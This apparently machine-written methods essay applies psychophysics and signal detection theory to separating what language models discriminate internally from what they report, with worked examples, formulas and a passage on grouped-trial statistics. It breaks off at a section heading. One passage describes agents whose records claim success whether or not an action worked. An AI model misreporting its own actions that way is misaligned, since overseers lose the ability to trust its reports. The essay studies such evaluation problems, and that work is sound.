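# Measuring what a language model can discriminate apart from what it reports

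## What a model can tell apart and what it says

A language model can carry information that distinguishes two kinds of input and still give the same answer to both. Finding out what the model can distinguish therefore requires measures that do not take its answers at face value. Most of these measures come from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that studies how well people detect and compare stimuli. Psychologists have argued about the underlying problem since the 1880s.

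Suppose a tester shows a model 100 statements, 50 true and 50 false, and asks whether each one is true. If the model always answers "yes", it scores 50%, which is chance level, whether or not it can tell true from false. It may have no information about which statements are true, or it may have that information but lean so heavily towards "yes" that the information never changes its answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a small model of the second kind, which answered "yes" all 1,200 times although its internal activity separated the valid cases from the invalid ones. The same problem arises when a model always chooses the same position. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models had to pick which of two stories contained a secret. A model that always picked the first story would score 50% over both orders of each pair, however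 well it could discriminate.

Here, a model discriminates between two kinds of input if its responses or internal states differ between them, whatever it says about them. Its report is the answer it states in text. Response bias is a tendency to give one answer rather than another regardless of the input. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". Average accuracy can hide this bias. For example, a model that gets 98% of the "yes" cases right and 40% of the "no" cases averages 69%. Models can also favour an option because of its position in the prompt. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which covers ten leading models and 1.35 million trials, points out that a single "yes" combines a verdict on the question, a preference for the word and a preference for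 whichever option the prompt printed first.

A tester who mistakes such a lean for inability will fail to record an ability that another prompt may bring out. Laubrock (2026) notes in *Represented but misread* that honesty is also at stake when a model's answers do not reflect what it represents. But a false answer counts against a model's honesty only if the model had the information, which the answer alone cannot show.

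### The human precedent

People show the same split between what they can tell apart and what they say. In inattentional blindness, someone busy with one task fails to report an obvious object that appears unexpectedly. In the famous example, viewers count the passes among a group of basketball players, and about half miss a person in a gorilla suit who walks through the group. Experimenters usually test for this blindness by asking viewers whether they noticed anything unusual, and many have taken "no" to mean that the viewer saw nothing.

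Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested that inference on more than 25,000 people in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*. In the first experiment, participants saw a cross for a fifth of a second on each trial and judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross, near the edge of the display. The experimenters asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of 374 participants, 107 said they had noticed nothing, but 63.6% of those 107 chose the correct side, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment the line was either red or blue, and 58.5% of the people who denied noticing anything chose the correct colour.

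These effects are modest and were measured across groups. Each person could be surprised only once, so the experimenters pooled the answers and analysed them as if they came from a single observer. The effects also don't hold for every feature. When the unexpected object was a shape that drifted across the display for several seconds, people who denied seeing it still did better than chance on its colour and shape, but not on its location.

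Other participants were shown no extra object and answered the same questions. Their answers are needed to tell poor sight from reluctance, because a reluctant observer says "no" too often in both conditions. In the largest experiment, 7.2% of the people shown no object said "yes", while 29% of those shown one said "no". On the simplest model of the decision, an unbiased observer would make the two errors about equally often, so this group was biased towards "no". Participants may have doubted that what they saw counted as unusual, or worried that a "yes" would suggest they weren't paying attention to their task.

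The trials without an object also showed that the follow-up question was biased. In the colour experiment, 78% of the people who had seen no line guessed that it was blue. The raw percentage of correct colours is therefore a poor guide to what people could discriminate.

The result's implications for experience are much less clear. Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, describe the difficulty, known as the criterion problem. A criterion is the amount of evidence at which an observer's answer switches from "no" to "yes". Two explanations fit a person who says "I did not see it" but then guesses better than chance. They may have perceived the object only unconsciously, or they may have had a faint conscious experience that fell short of a cautious criterion.

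The 2025 review *New methods, old questions* traces this dispute to an 1884 experiment in which Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had people compare pressures on a finger. Participants who reported no awareness of a difference still picked the right answer more often than chance. Researchers who define awareness as whatever a person can discriminate would take this as proof of awareness, while those who define it as what a person says they experienced would take it as proof of unconscious perception.

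Nartker and colleagues favour degraded conscious vision, though they call that claim tentative. Their reviewers, whose comments eLife published alongside the article, were not persuaded. One asked whether the guesses might come from subliminal priming, an influence on behaviour without awareness. Another recalculated the results of the first experiment, in which 107 people noticed nothing, and 68 of them chose the right side and 39 the wrong one. If about as many people guessed right by luck as guessed wrong, only 29 had real information, and the rate of blindness drops from 28.6% to 20.9%, which is still substantial. This calculation is correct if each person either saw the line or guessed blindly, but the experimenters reject that assumption because they think perception comes in degrees.

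The same reviewer objected more sharply to a result from a later experiment, in which 204 people were highly confident that they had noticed nothing but, as a group, still beat chance at saying which side the line was on. Eighteen of them were also highly confident about the side, and 14 of those 18 were right. The reviewer thought they might have misread the confidence scale, and expected the effect to vanish without those 14.

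Amerio and colleagues tried to avoid the criterion by using a comparison, which does not require anyone to decide how much visibility counts as "seen". They showed 12 people two pairs of short vertical lines in succession, one pair slightly out of alignment, and asked in which pair the offset was more visible. They found some signs of discrimination without awareness, but these were not conclusive. The model that fitted best was an observer with slightly imperfect conscious access to the evidence.

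Testers of language models can use two measurements from the human work without taking a view on whether a model experiences anything. The first is a question whose answers can show discrimination even in people who deny noticing anything. The second is a set of trials without the object, which reveal any bias toward a particular answer.

In a pilot study by Laubrock, four commercial models judged short German chat messages, some written by students and the rest by two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. No model called more than 16% of the machine-written messages "AI" under any of five wordings of the prompt. GPT-5.4 recognised at most 7% of its own messages and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. The models' confidence ratings contained more information than these labels. In a random pair of one machine-written and one human message, Claude Opus 4.6 rated the machine-written one nearer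 to "AI" between 69% and 90% of the time, depending on the wording. Chance is 50%. For GPT-5.4 the range was 53% to 73%, and the low end is barely above chance. For the smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, it was 20% to 34%, so that model tended to rate the human message nearer to "AI". A bias towards "human" cannot explain this reversal, because it would shift the ratings of all messages alike and leave their order unchanged.

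### From text to answer

A language model is a computer program, so an experimenter with full access to it can record every step between the stimulus and the reply. When the subject is a person, the experimenter can only infer what happens in between.

The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer it computes a hidden state for every token, a long list of numbers that depends only on that token and the ones before it. The program computes the next token from the hidden state at the last position, so when a prompt contains a text followed by a question about it, information about the text has to reach that position to affect the answer.

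A final calculation turns that last hidden state into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program converts the logits into probabilities and chooses either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. A one-word answer takes a single round. In a longer reply, each token depends on the ones already chosen, and the reply may not reach a verdict for hundreds of tokens, or at all.

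A difference between two statements can reach the logits and still not appear in the model's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logits of "yes" and "no" are 9 and 4 for a true statement, and 7 and 6 for a false one. A program that picks the highest logit prints "yes" both times. But the gap between the two logits, called the margin, is 5 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. If "yes" and "no" were the only candidates, those margins would give "yes" a probability of about 99% in the first case and 73% in the second. The model has discriminated between the statements, but its report is the same for both. The step that turns hidden states into an answer is called the readout.

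### Four places to measure

A tester can look for discrimination at four points along this path. Each needs more access to the model than the one before.

| Where | What the tester records | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Whatever the model writes, which the tester then sorts into "yes", "no" or neither | Any chat window |
| Forced answer | One answer from a fixed list | A prompt that names the options; for a strict version, control over which tokens the program may choose |
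| Answer probabilities | The logits or probabilities of the permitted answers | An interface that returns these scores, or the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) |
| Hidden states | The lists of numbers at chosen layers and positions | The weights, or the developer's cooperation |

The last three can describe the same event. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about audio, compares the chosen token, the scores of the options and the hidden state at the step where the model produces its first answer token. Any disagreement between them must arise in the readout, since the prompt and the computation are identical. Free text is a less precise measure. One of the larger models in the study by Villuri and colleagues wrote neither "yes" nor "no" in 113 of its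 1,200 replies, and a tester who marks those replies wrong is partly measuring whether the model follows the format.

Even when a model's scores are available, they need careful interpretation. The method in *RBCorr* (2026) takes the scores before the program draws a token and counts the highest-scoring option as the answer. It also adds together the scores for variants of a word, because "Yes" with a space in front and "Yes" without one are different tokens. A number that looks like a probability may also be something else. Four of the models in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), including GPT-6 Luna, return separate confidence values, but the study's probability analyses use the probability of the selected answer instead. Another model, Qwen3-8B, stated probabilities that did not always agree with the answer it had selected. A confidence value that a model writes out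 is itself a report and can have its own bias.

When a company runs a model on its own servers, outsiders can't examine its hidden states, which limits what they can conclude. *Claim Laundering* (2026) examines models that score whether an AI agent's last action took effect. In the hard cases, the agent's record contains a claim of success whether or not the action worked. On such cases in a shopping task, a hosted model called Jev scored a real success above a failure only 52% of the time, close to chance. For models with downloadable weights, the researchers could also train probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from the hidden states. Across all cases, including easy ones, the probes ranked successes above failures 77% to 100% of the time. Nobody outside the company can run that test on Jev, so its near-chance result may mean either that its hidden states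 lack the evidence or that the readout loses it.

Probes can recover the correct answer from a model far more often than the model gives it. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight models 80 yes/no questions about what follows from premises that contradict common sense, for example that smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes recovered the correct answer at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' own answers were correct between 35% and 52.5% of the time.

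A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can read the information from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports that the form in which a model has to express its judgment can disrupt a probe on the final hidden state, even when the judgment remains readable by other means.

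## Building trials for a model that has no sensory noise

A person who sees the same faint light twice registers it differently each time, because the number of photons that reach the retina varies at random and the nervous system adds its own variation. *Noise in Cognition* (2025) describes the usual measure of human performance under such noise, which is the difference between two stimuli at which people reach a target accuracy, such as 75% correct. Sensitivity also depends on noise, because it is the distance between the evidence for the two kinds of input divided by the evidence's spread. In a simple detection experiment, much of that spread comes from the observer.

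Psychologists can measure how much of the variability in answers comes from the observer by running the same trials twice. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* used blocks of 50 trials in which the last 25 repeated the first 25 in a new order. The stimulus contributes the same thing to the decision both times, so a changed answer must come from internal noise. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* applies the method to language by having people judge twice whether a string of letters is a word.

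A language model with fixed weights would pass this test with perfect agreement. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) points out that identical inputs produce identical computations and logits. The model's internal noise is therefore zero, which leaves sensitivity undefined. In the earlier example, the margin is 5 for the true statement and 1 for the false one, so the distance is 4. The spread at each statement is 0, and 4 cannot be divided by 0. The model also has no equivalent of the human threshold. If a tester gradually strengthens the evidence in one text, the most probable answer changes from "no" to "yes" at a single point, and there is no range in which the model is right 75% of the time.

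A model with no sensory noise is infinitely sensitive in a trivial sense, because almost any two different texts produce some difference in its hidden states. But a tester wants to know whether the hidden states for true statements as a class differ from those for false ones. One example of each can't show that, because the two will also differ in topic, length and wording.

### Variation that comes from the server

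A prompt sent twice to a hosted model can return slightly different logits. Computers round as they add, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits. Servers process several users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be deterministic for a given batch and still vary between batches. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these differences can change the answer when the top two logits are close.

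Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities varied when they ran prompts 50 times alongside varying batches of other prompts. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. But most of these probabilities were close to zero, where even a real change in the logits barely changes the probability. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, so answers to a yes/no question are most susceptible to this variation when the model is evenly split.

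This variation is a poor replacement for sensory noise because it depends on the other traffic on the machine, not on how hard the stimulus is to read. The tester should keep the batch size fixed where possible, repeat a sample of trials, and set aside any answer whose margin is smaller than the differences between repeats.

### What can stand in for noise

The most useful substitute for sensory noise is variation among items. The tester writes many texts that carry equally strong evidence for the property but differ in everything else. Kumaran and colleagues did this with pictures, as experiments on motion perception do when they redraw a cloud of dots on every trial but keep the same share moving together. The margins then vary from item to item. If they average 5 for the true statements and 1 for the false ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in each class, the sensitivity is (5 − 1) /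 2 = 2. A narrower set, with statements about capital cities only, might have the same averages but a standard deviation of 1, which would give the same model a sensitivity of 4.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this kind of variation data noise and separates it from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. Data noise remains even if the model always gives the same answer to each question. If such a model gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right, that count has a standard deviation of 5, because another equally good set of 100 would have contained different questions.

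A second option is to vary the wording of the prompt. This measures how well the model maintains a distinction across rephrasings, but not whether the distinction extends to new items. Rewording can also shift the model's criterion for answering "yes". If one wording produces many "yes" answers and another few, pooling them tends to give a lower sensitivity than either wording gives alone. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which tested how faint a pattern models could detect in an image, avoided this by fitting a separate detection curve for each wording and averaging afterwards.

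The third option is to let the program draw its answer at random. The program divides the logits by a setting called temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the draw more random. With two possible answers, drawing at temperature T is mathematically the same as adding random noise of scale T to the margin and answering "yes" if the total is above zero. For margins of 5 and 1, the distance between them in units of that noise is 4 at a temperature of 1, 8 at a temperature of 0.5 and 2 at a temperature of 2. The tester can therefore produce any sensitivity by changing the temperature, while the model's evidence stays the same.

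Temperature is a bigger problem in longer answers, because raising it changes which answer the model writes and therefore what is being judged. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature works like a change of reward in a human experiment, which shifts the criterion without changing sensitivity. Three small models answered factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials, and Cacioli measured how well the probability of each answer separated right answers from wrong ones (the AUC). Between the lowest temperature and the highest, the criterion moved as predicted, but the AUC also rose by 0.071 to 0.146. The models had not become more knowledgeable, and the share of trivia questions that one of them answered correctly fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

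Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness of sampling but can increase the variance between questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers true/false questions on which the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero each probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Reading the probabilities directly avoids both the randomness and the added variance. That isn't possible for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning it happened to produce. Random sampling is then part of the behaviour under test, so the tester should sample at the temperature of normal use and average over several replies.

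Whichever substitute for sensory noise the tester chooses, the spread comes at least partly from the tester's decisions, so a measured sensitivity depends on both the model and the population of items and prompts. Miller likewise assumes that the questions in a test are a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. Two models can therefore be compared on the same items, but a model's sensitivity can't be compared directly with a person's, which includes internal noise that the model lacks.

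### When items have thresholds of their own

Variation among items can produce a smooth response curve even when the observer has no noise. Experimenters who study people face a milder form of this problem. In an early example, *Artificial mental phenomena*, Liang and Acuna (2019) applied two-choice tests from psychophysics to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs use to represent words. They blended a male and a female word in varying proportions and scored which of the two fitted an occupation better. Their theory assumes a noisy observer, but the system always picks the higher score. For one occupation and one pair of words, the answer changes at a single blend, so a smooth curve can arise only from pooling words whose answers change at different blends.

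Pooling can also make a smooth process look abrupt. Pieter van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, examined a test from brain research. In the original experiment, 20 people heard a vowel in noise at different volumes, and the researchers reduced each brain recording to one number. They compared two descriptions of those numbers. In the graded description, the responses at each volume form one cluster, which shifts steadily as the sound gets louder. In the two-state description, each response belongs to either a low or a high cluster, and a louder sound makes the high one more likely. One theory of consciousness predicts two states near the limit of hearing.

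The version for language models replaces volume with clues. Each text has eight slots, and zero to eight of them hold a clue about an unnamed target, such as an animal. The rest hold filler statements about other things. A probe computes one number from the model's hidden states for each text. The model adds no noise, so among texts with the same number of clues, the probe's output varies only with the choice of target, clues, fillers, positions and surrounding text.

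Before using the test on a model, van Rooyen ran it on 12,000 simulated datasets, all known to be graded. Using the two descriptions from the human study unchanged, the test wrongly found two states in 989 of them. Of these errors, 651 came from the 1,000 datasets in which the targets' thresholds (the number of clues at which the response reaches its halfway point) differed most. The test gave the correct answer for none of those 1,000. The other 338 errors came from datasets in which responses were much more scattered for some targets than for others. There were no errors when the targets were alike.

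An invented case with two targets shows how differing thresholds mislead:

1. The response to each target rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as clues are added. For "otter" it reaches one half at one clue, and for "walrus" at seven.
2. At four clues, the otter texts give responses around 0.95 and the walrus texts around 0.05.
3. The tester pools all the texts with four clues and sees one cluster near 0.95, another near 0.05 and nothing in between.
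4. The graded description allows only one threshold for all targets, so it predicts a single cluster around 0.5, where there are no responses at all.
5. The two-state description predicts two clusters, fits better and wins, although neither target ever jumped between states.

The solution is to let each item have its own threshold and scatter. When van Rooyen added graded and two-state descriptions that allowed for this, the test found two states in none of the 12,000 graded datasets and in 599 of the 600 datasets that had two. The 989 errors depend on which settings van Rooyen chose to simulate, so they are not an error rate for the human test. The zero overstates the revised test's accuracy, because the test included the same processes that had generated the graded data.

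Simpler measures need the same caution, because an average over a mixed set of items can fail to describe any of them. A tester should therefore look at the margin for each item before pooling. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* recommends this for people's judgments of sentences, and shows how to compute sensitivity and bias for each item to check whether a few items account for the result.

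### From a property to a set of trials

The first step is to define the property precisely enough that two people would label the texts the same way. For example, a tester who wants to study lies but collects false statements is measuring sensitivity to falsehood, since honest mistakes are also false. The definition should also cover what counts as not having the property, because the negative trials determine what a false alarm means.

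Good negative trials are foils, which resemble the positive trials in everything but the property being tested. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes a classic experiment in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. They accepted 92% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions and only 8% of the invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. If the experiment had used only those two kinds of argument, the participants would have seemed very good at logic. But they also accepted 92% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and only 46% of the valid arguments with unbelievable ones, so much of their apparent logic was a response to believability. Villuri and colleagues built similar foils for logic problems and mazes.

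The tester should include equal numbers of positive and negative trials at every level of difficulty and for every topic. Half of the questions should be worded so that "yes" is the correct answer for a positive case, and half so that "no" is. Each trial should start a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. This is easier with a model than with a person, who remembers previous trials.

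Foils written by hand often contain clues that their author missed. Positive texts may be longer, for instance, or contain "not" more often. To check, the tester can train a simple classifier on surface features such as length, punctuation and word counts, and test it on items it has not seen. All versions of an item must be in the same set, whether training or test. If the classifier clearly beats chance, the surface features reveal the answer and the items need rewriting. If it performs at chance, that rules out only the features it was given. It also helps to run the model on texts with the decisive sentence removed, because any remaining ability to separate the classes must come from something else.

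### Counting related trials as one

Ten paraphrases of a question are not ten independent pieces of evidence, and treating them as independent can understate the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. Miller computed standard errors on three public tests, with and without allowing for related questions. Allowing for them made the standard error 1.1 times as large for a set of school reading exercises, 1.88 times as large for mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 3.05 times as large for a test with many questions about each passage.

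Resampling whole groups deals with this. The tester draws 60 groups at random with replacement from the original 60, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn group keeps all its trials, including repeated answers to the same question, as in the software package *evalci* (2026). The tester then recomputes the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the sensitivity, and repeats the procedure about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the uncertainty interval.

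The method needs a fair number of groups. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 as the usual minimum for a related method, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard formulas fail with fewer than a few hundred items. In that paper's simulations of grouped questions, a Bayesian model that represents the groups did better. Resampling can also produce too narrow a spread, as it did in six of the twelve graded settings of van Rooyen's revised test, partly because the procedure drew targets only from within families of eight.

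For planning, *GYROval* quotes a formula from survey research. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of trials in a group and ρ is the correlation between those trials. Dividing the number of trials by this factor gives the equivalent number of independent trials.

### A small worked set

Suppose the property is that a short text contradicts itself. Each scenario has two sentences, which vary in three ways: whether a shop is open or closed, which day the first sentence names, and which day the second names. This gives eight texts, four of which contain a contradiction. Here are half of them, and the other half swap Monday and Friday:

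| First sentence | Second sentence | Contradiction | Same day twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery is open only on Mondays. | Ana bought bread at its counter on a Monday. | No | Yes |
| The bakery is open only on Mondays. | Ana bought bread at its counter on a Friday. | Yes | No |
| The bakery is closed only on Mondays. | Ana bought bread at its counter on a Monday. | Yes | Yes |
| The bakery is closed only on Mondays. | Ana bought bread at its counter on a Friday. | No | No |

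The "closed" sentences prevent a program from sorting the texts by checking whether each one names the same day twice. With only the "open" sentences, that check would sort every text correctly, even though every word would occur equally often in both classes and a classifier that adds up word counts could not tell the classes apart. In the full set, the three choices together determine the answer, but no one or two of them predict it.

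The tester writes 60 scenarios with different shops, people and purchases, which makes 480 texts, 240 of them contradictory. The tester gives the model each text twice in separate conversations, asking once whether any statement contradicts another and once whether all the statements are consistent. The tester computes the hit and false-alarm rates separately for each question. A model that leans towards "yes" will report too many contradictions on the first question and too few on the second. Sixty further trials contain only the sentence about Ana, which leaves nothing to contradict, so a model that reports contradictions there is not responding to evidence.

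To make the task harder, the tester can put neutral sentences between the two that matter, using the same number in all eight versions of a scenario. Performance may drop after five neutral sentences in the bakery scenario but only after forty in the ferry office one, so the tester needs to plot performance against the number of neutral sentences for each scenario before averaging across them.

The 240 contradictory texts come in groups of four. If the correlation within a group is 0.3, the grouping multiplies the variance of the hit rate by 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9, so the texts give as much information as about 126 independent trials. A hit rate of 80% would then be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, compared with 5 if the tester ignored the grouping. Adding a paraphrase of the question to each scenario would double the trials to 480, but at the same correlation they would be equivalent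 to only about 155 independent trials. Doubling the scenarios to 120 instead would take the same number of runs and be equivalent to about 253.

Sampling repeated answers to one question has the same diminishing returns. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, averaging two sampled answers per question reduces the variance by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires new questions.

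## Computing sensitivity and bias from yes/no answers and confidence ratings

Two numbers summarize a model's yes/no answers. The hit rate, H, is the share of "yes" answers on trials that have the property, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of "yes" answers on trials that lack it. The corresponding shares of "no" answers are 1 − H and 1 − F, so they add no information.

Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate measures ability on its own, because a readiness to say "yes" raises both. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a radiologist's 1949 report that colleagues sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. They differed partly because some needed less evidence than others to report a disease. Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, separates this readiness to report a disease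 from the ability to read the X-ray.

### Two bell curves and a cut-off

The theory assumes that an observer bases each answer on a single number, the amount of evidence. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy gives the example of a person on a foggy street who combines a sound like footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume into one impression of whether someone is approaching. The number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next, so it can also be high on an empty street.

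For a language model, the evidence varies mainly from text to text, because some contradictions are obvious, others are easy to miss, and some consistent texts look contradictory. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for consistent texts and one for contradictory texts. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the curves' centres, measured in standard deviations of either curve. The model answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. The bias measure, c, is the criterion's distance from the midpoint between the two centres.

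The tester sees only how often the model says "yes" and has to work back from those rates to the distances. The function z converts each rate p into the point that has a share p of the area to its left under a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of 1, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel, the function is called NORMSINV.

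The formulas then follow in four steps:

1. The curve for the contradictory texts has its centre d'/2 above the midpoint, and the criterion is c above the midpoint. The centre is therefore d'/2 − c above the criterion, which gives z(H) = d'/2 − c.
2. The curve for the consistent texts has its centre d'/2 below the midpoint, which gives z(F) = −d'/2 − c.
3. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes c and leaves d' = z(H) − z(F).
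4. Adding them removes d' and leaves c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2.

A negative c means that the model leans towards "yes", and a positive c that it leans towards "no".

Suppose one model has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.60, and another has 0.40 and 0.10. With equal numbers of each kind of text, both are right 65% of the time. For the first model, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.60) is 0.25, so d' is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 and c is −(1.28 + 0.25)/2 = −0.77. For the second, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is again 1.03 but c is +0.77. The two models discriminate equally well, but the first says "yes" on weaker evidence than the second.

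The models' biases also lower their accuracy somewhat. With the same d' and a criterion at the midpoint, a model would have a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, and be right 70% of the time. If c were −2, accuracy would fall to 53%, though sensitivity would be unchanged.

A criterion away from the midpoint can still be the best one. Landy derives the criterion that gives an observer the highest expected reward, given how common the property is and how serious each kind of error is. If both errors are equally serious, the best value of c is ln(r)/d', where r is the number of negative cases for each positive one. The second model's c of +0.77 would be ideal if consistent texts were 2.2 times as common as contradictory ones. It is too cautious for a balanced set, but the prompt rarely includes the information that the set is balanced.

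Measured biases can be smaller than in this example. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks, each with two possible answers. When the prompt mentioned no risks, c was between −0.13 and +0.39 for every combination of model and task.

The formulas assume that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and a single pair of rates cannot test either assumption. They also assume that the criterion is the same for every text, which is doubtful for a language model because a text's style may bias the model towards answering "yes". Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, explains that variation in the criterion counts as part of the spread of the evidence, because the answer depends only on the difference between the evidence and the criterion. A criterion that shifts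 from text to text therefore lowers d'.

### When a rate is 0 or 1

A bell curve never reaches zero, so z(1) is infinite and z(0) is minus infinity. If a model says "yes" to all 50 contradictory texts and to 30 of 50 consistent ones, the formula gives no usable value for d'.

The log-linear correction solves this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. The rates become 50.5/51 = 0.990 and 30.5/51 = 0.598, and d' is 2.09. Its advocates recommend applying it to every data set, even when no rate is extreme. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a more common remedy that changes only the extreme rates, but they note that it gives biased estimates of sensitivity.

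No correction can supply the missing information. If a model makes no mistakes, its corrected d' depends on the size of the test. It is 4.67 with 50 texts of each kind and 6.18 with 500.

For a model that says "yes" to all 100 texts, both corrected rates are 0.990, so d' is exactly 0 and c is −2.33. The model may still be able to tell contradictory texts from consistent ones. Its criterion was below the evidence for every text in the test, so its answers could not depend on which kind it had read. Suppose the model's true d' is 2 and its c is −4. It would say "yes" to practically all contradictory texts and to 99.87% of consistent ones. In a test with 50 of each, it would have a 93% chance of saying "yes" every time, and the calculated d' would again be 0.

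An uncertainty interval doesn't reveal the problem either. When every answer is "yes", every resampled answer is also "yes", so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and the estimate looks certain. The correction can also produce a spurious result if the two kinds of trial differ in number. With 50 contradictory and 200 consistent texts, a model that always says "yes" gets a d' of −0.47, as if it tended to confuse the two. The tester should record the sensitivity of such a model as unknown and look for more graded evidence than yes/no answers.

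### A criterion or a sensory threshold

An older theory holds that an observer either detects a stimulus, because it crosses a fixed sensory threshold, or gets no information about it. *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* (Morales, Chiang and Lau, 2015) discusses a version called high-threshold theory, in which background noise never crosses the threshold, so every false alarm is a guess. A criterion differs from such a threshold because an observer whose evidence falls below it still has that evidence but answers "no".

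Suppose the observer detects a share p of the positive cases and guesses "yes" on a share g of all the others. Then F = g and H = p + (1 − p)g, which gives p = (H − F)/(1 − F). For the two models above, p is 0.75 and 0.33. On this theory, the model that leans towards "yes" detects more than twice as many contradictions as the other. Signal detection theory gives them the same sensitivity. One pair of rates from each model is not enough to tell which theory is right.

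Several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates can help distinguish signal detection theory from high-threshold theory, if they come from the same model with its criterion in different places. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lax. If the model can discriminate at all, signal detection theory predicts a curve that bows towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0. High-threshold theory predicts a straight line from a hit rate of p with no false alarms to the point where both rates are 1, where p is the probability that the model detects a signal that is present.

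If the two pairs of rates came from one model under two prompts, high-threshold theory could not explain both, because its line through the cautious pair reaches a hit rate of only 0.73 at a false-alarm rate of 0.60. A related theory with two thresholds predicts a straight line that fits both pairs, with the hit rate always 0.30 above the false-alarm rate. A third prompt that produced a false-alarm rate of 0.30 could distinguish this line from the curve, because the line predicts a hit rate of 0.60 and the curve predicts 0.69.

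Morales and colleagues report that people's ROC curves in visual experiments are usually bowed and rarely straight. The question is more disputed for memory, and some researchers combine the two theories. Confident errors are also hard to reconcile with a high threshold. In an experiment that Morales and colleagues re-examine, people located a target in one of four quadrants and said whether they had been aware of it. If awareness required the target to cross a threshold, nobody who was aware of it should have chosen the wrong quadrant. But people made such errors at rates of 11% with short exposures and 3.9% with long ones, and sneezes, blinks and slips of the hand explain at most 1%.

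Response bias can also distort estimates based on a fixed threshold. In *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of how faint a light mice can detect, thresholds calculated from the older, fixed-threshold theory correlated at −0.88 with the false-alarm rate, even after a correction for guessing. Mice that gave more false alarms therefore tended to appear to have better sight.

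These findings don't settle the shape of the ROC for a language model, whose evidence varies mainly because the texts differ. Suppose a third of the contradictions are so obvious that the model always finds them, and the rest leave no trace in its hidden states. The hit rate is then 1/3 plus 2/3 of the false-alarm rate, which is the straight line of high-threshold theory. The line would come from the choice of texts, even if the model's evidence could take any value. A tester who finds a straight ROC should therefore plot a separate ROC for each level of difficulty before concluding that the model has a threshold.

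### Several criteria from one set of ratings

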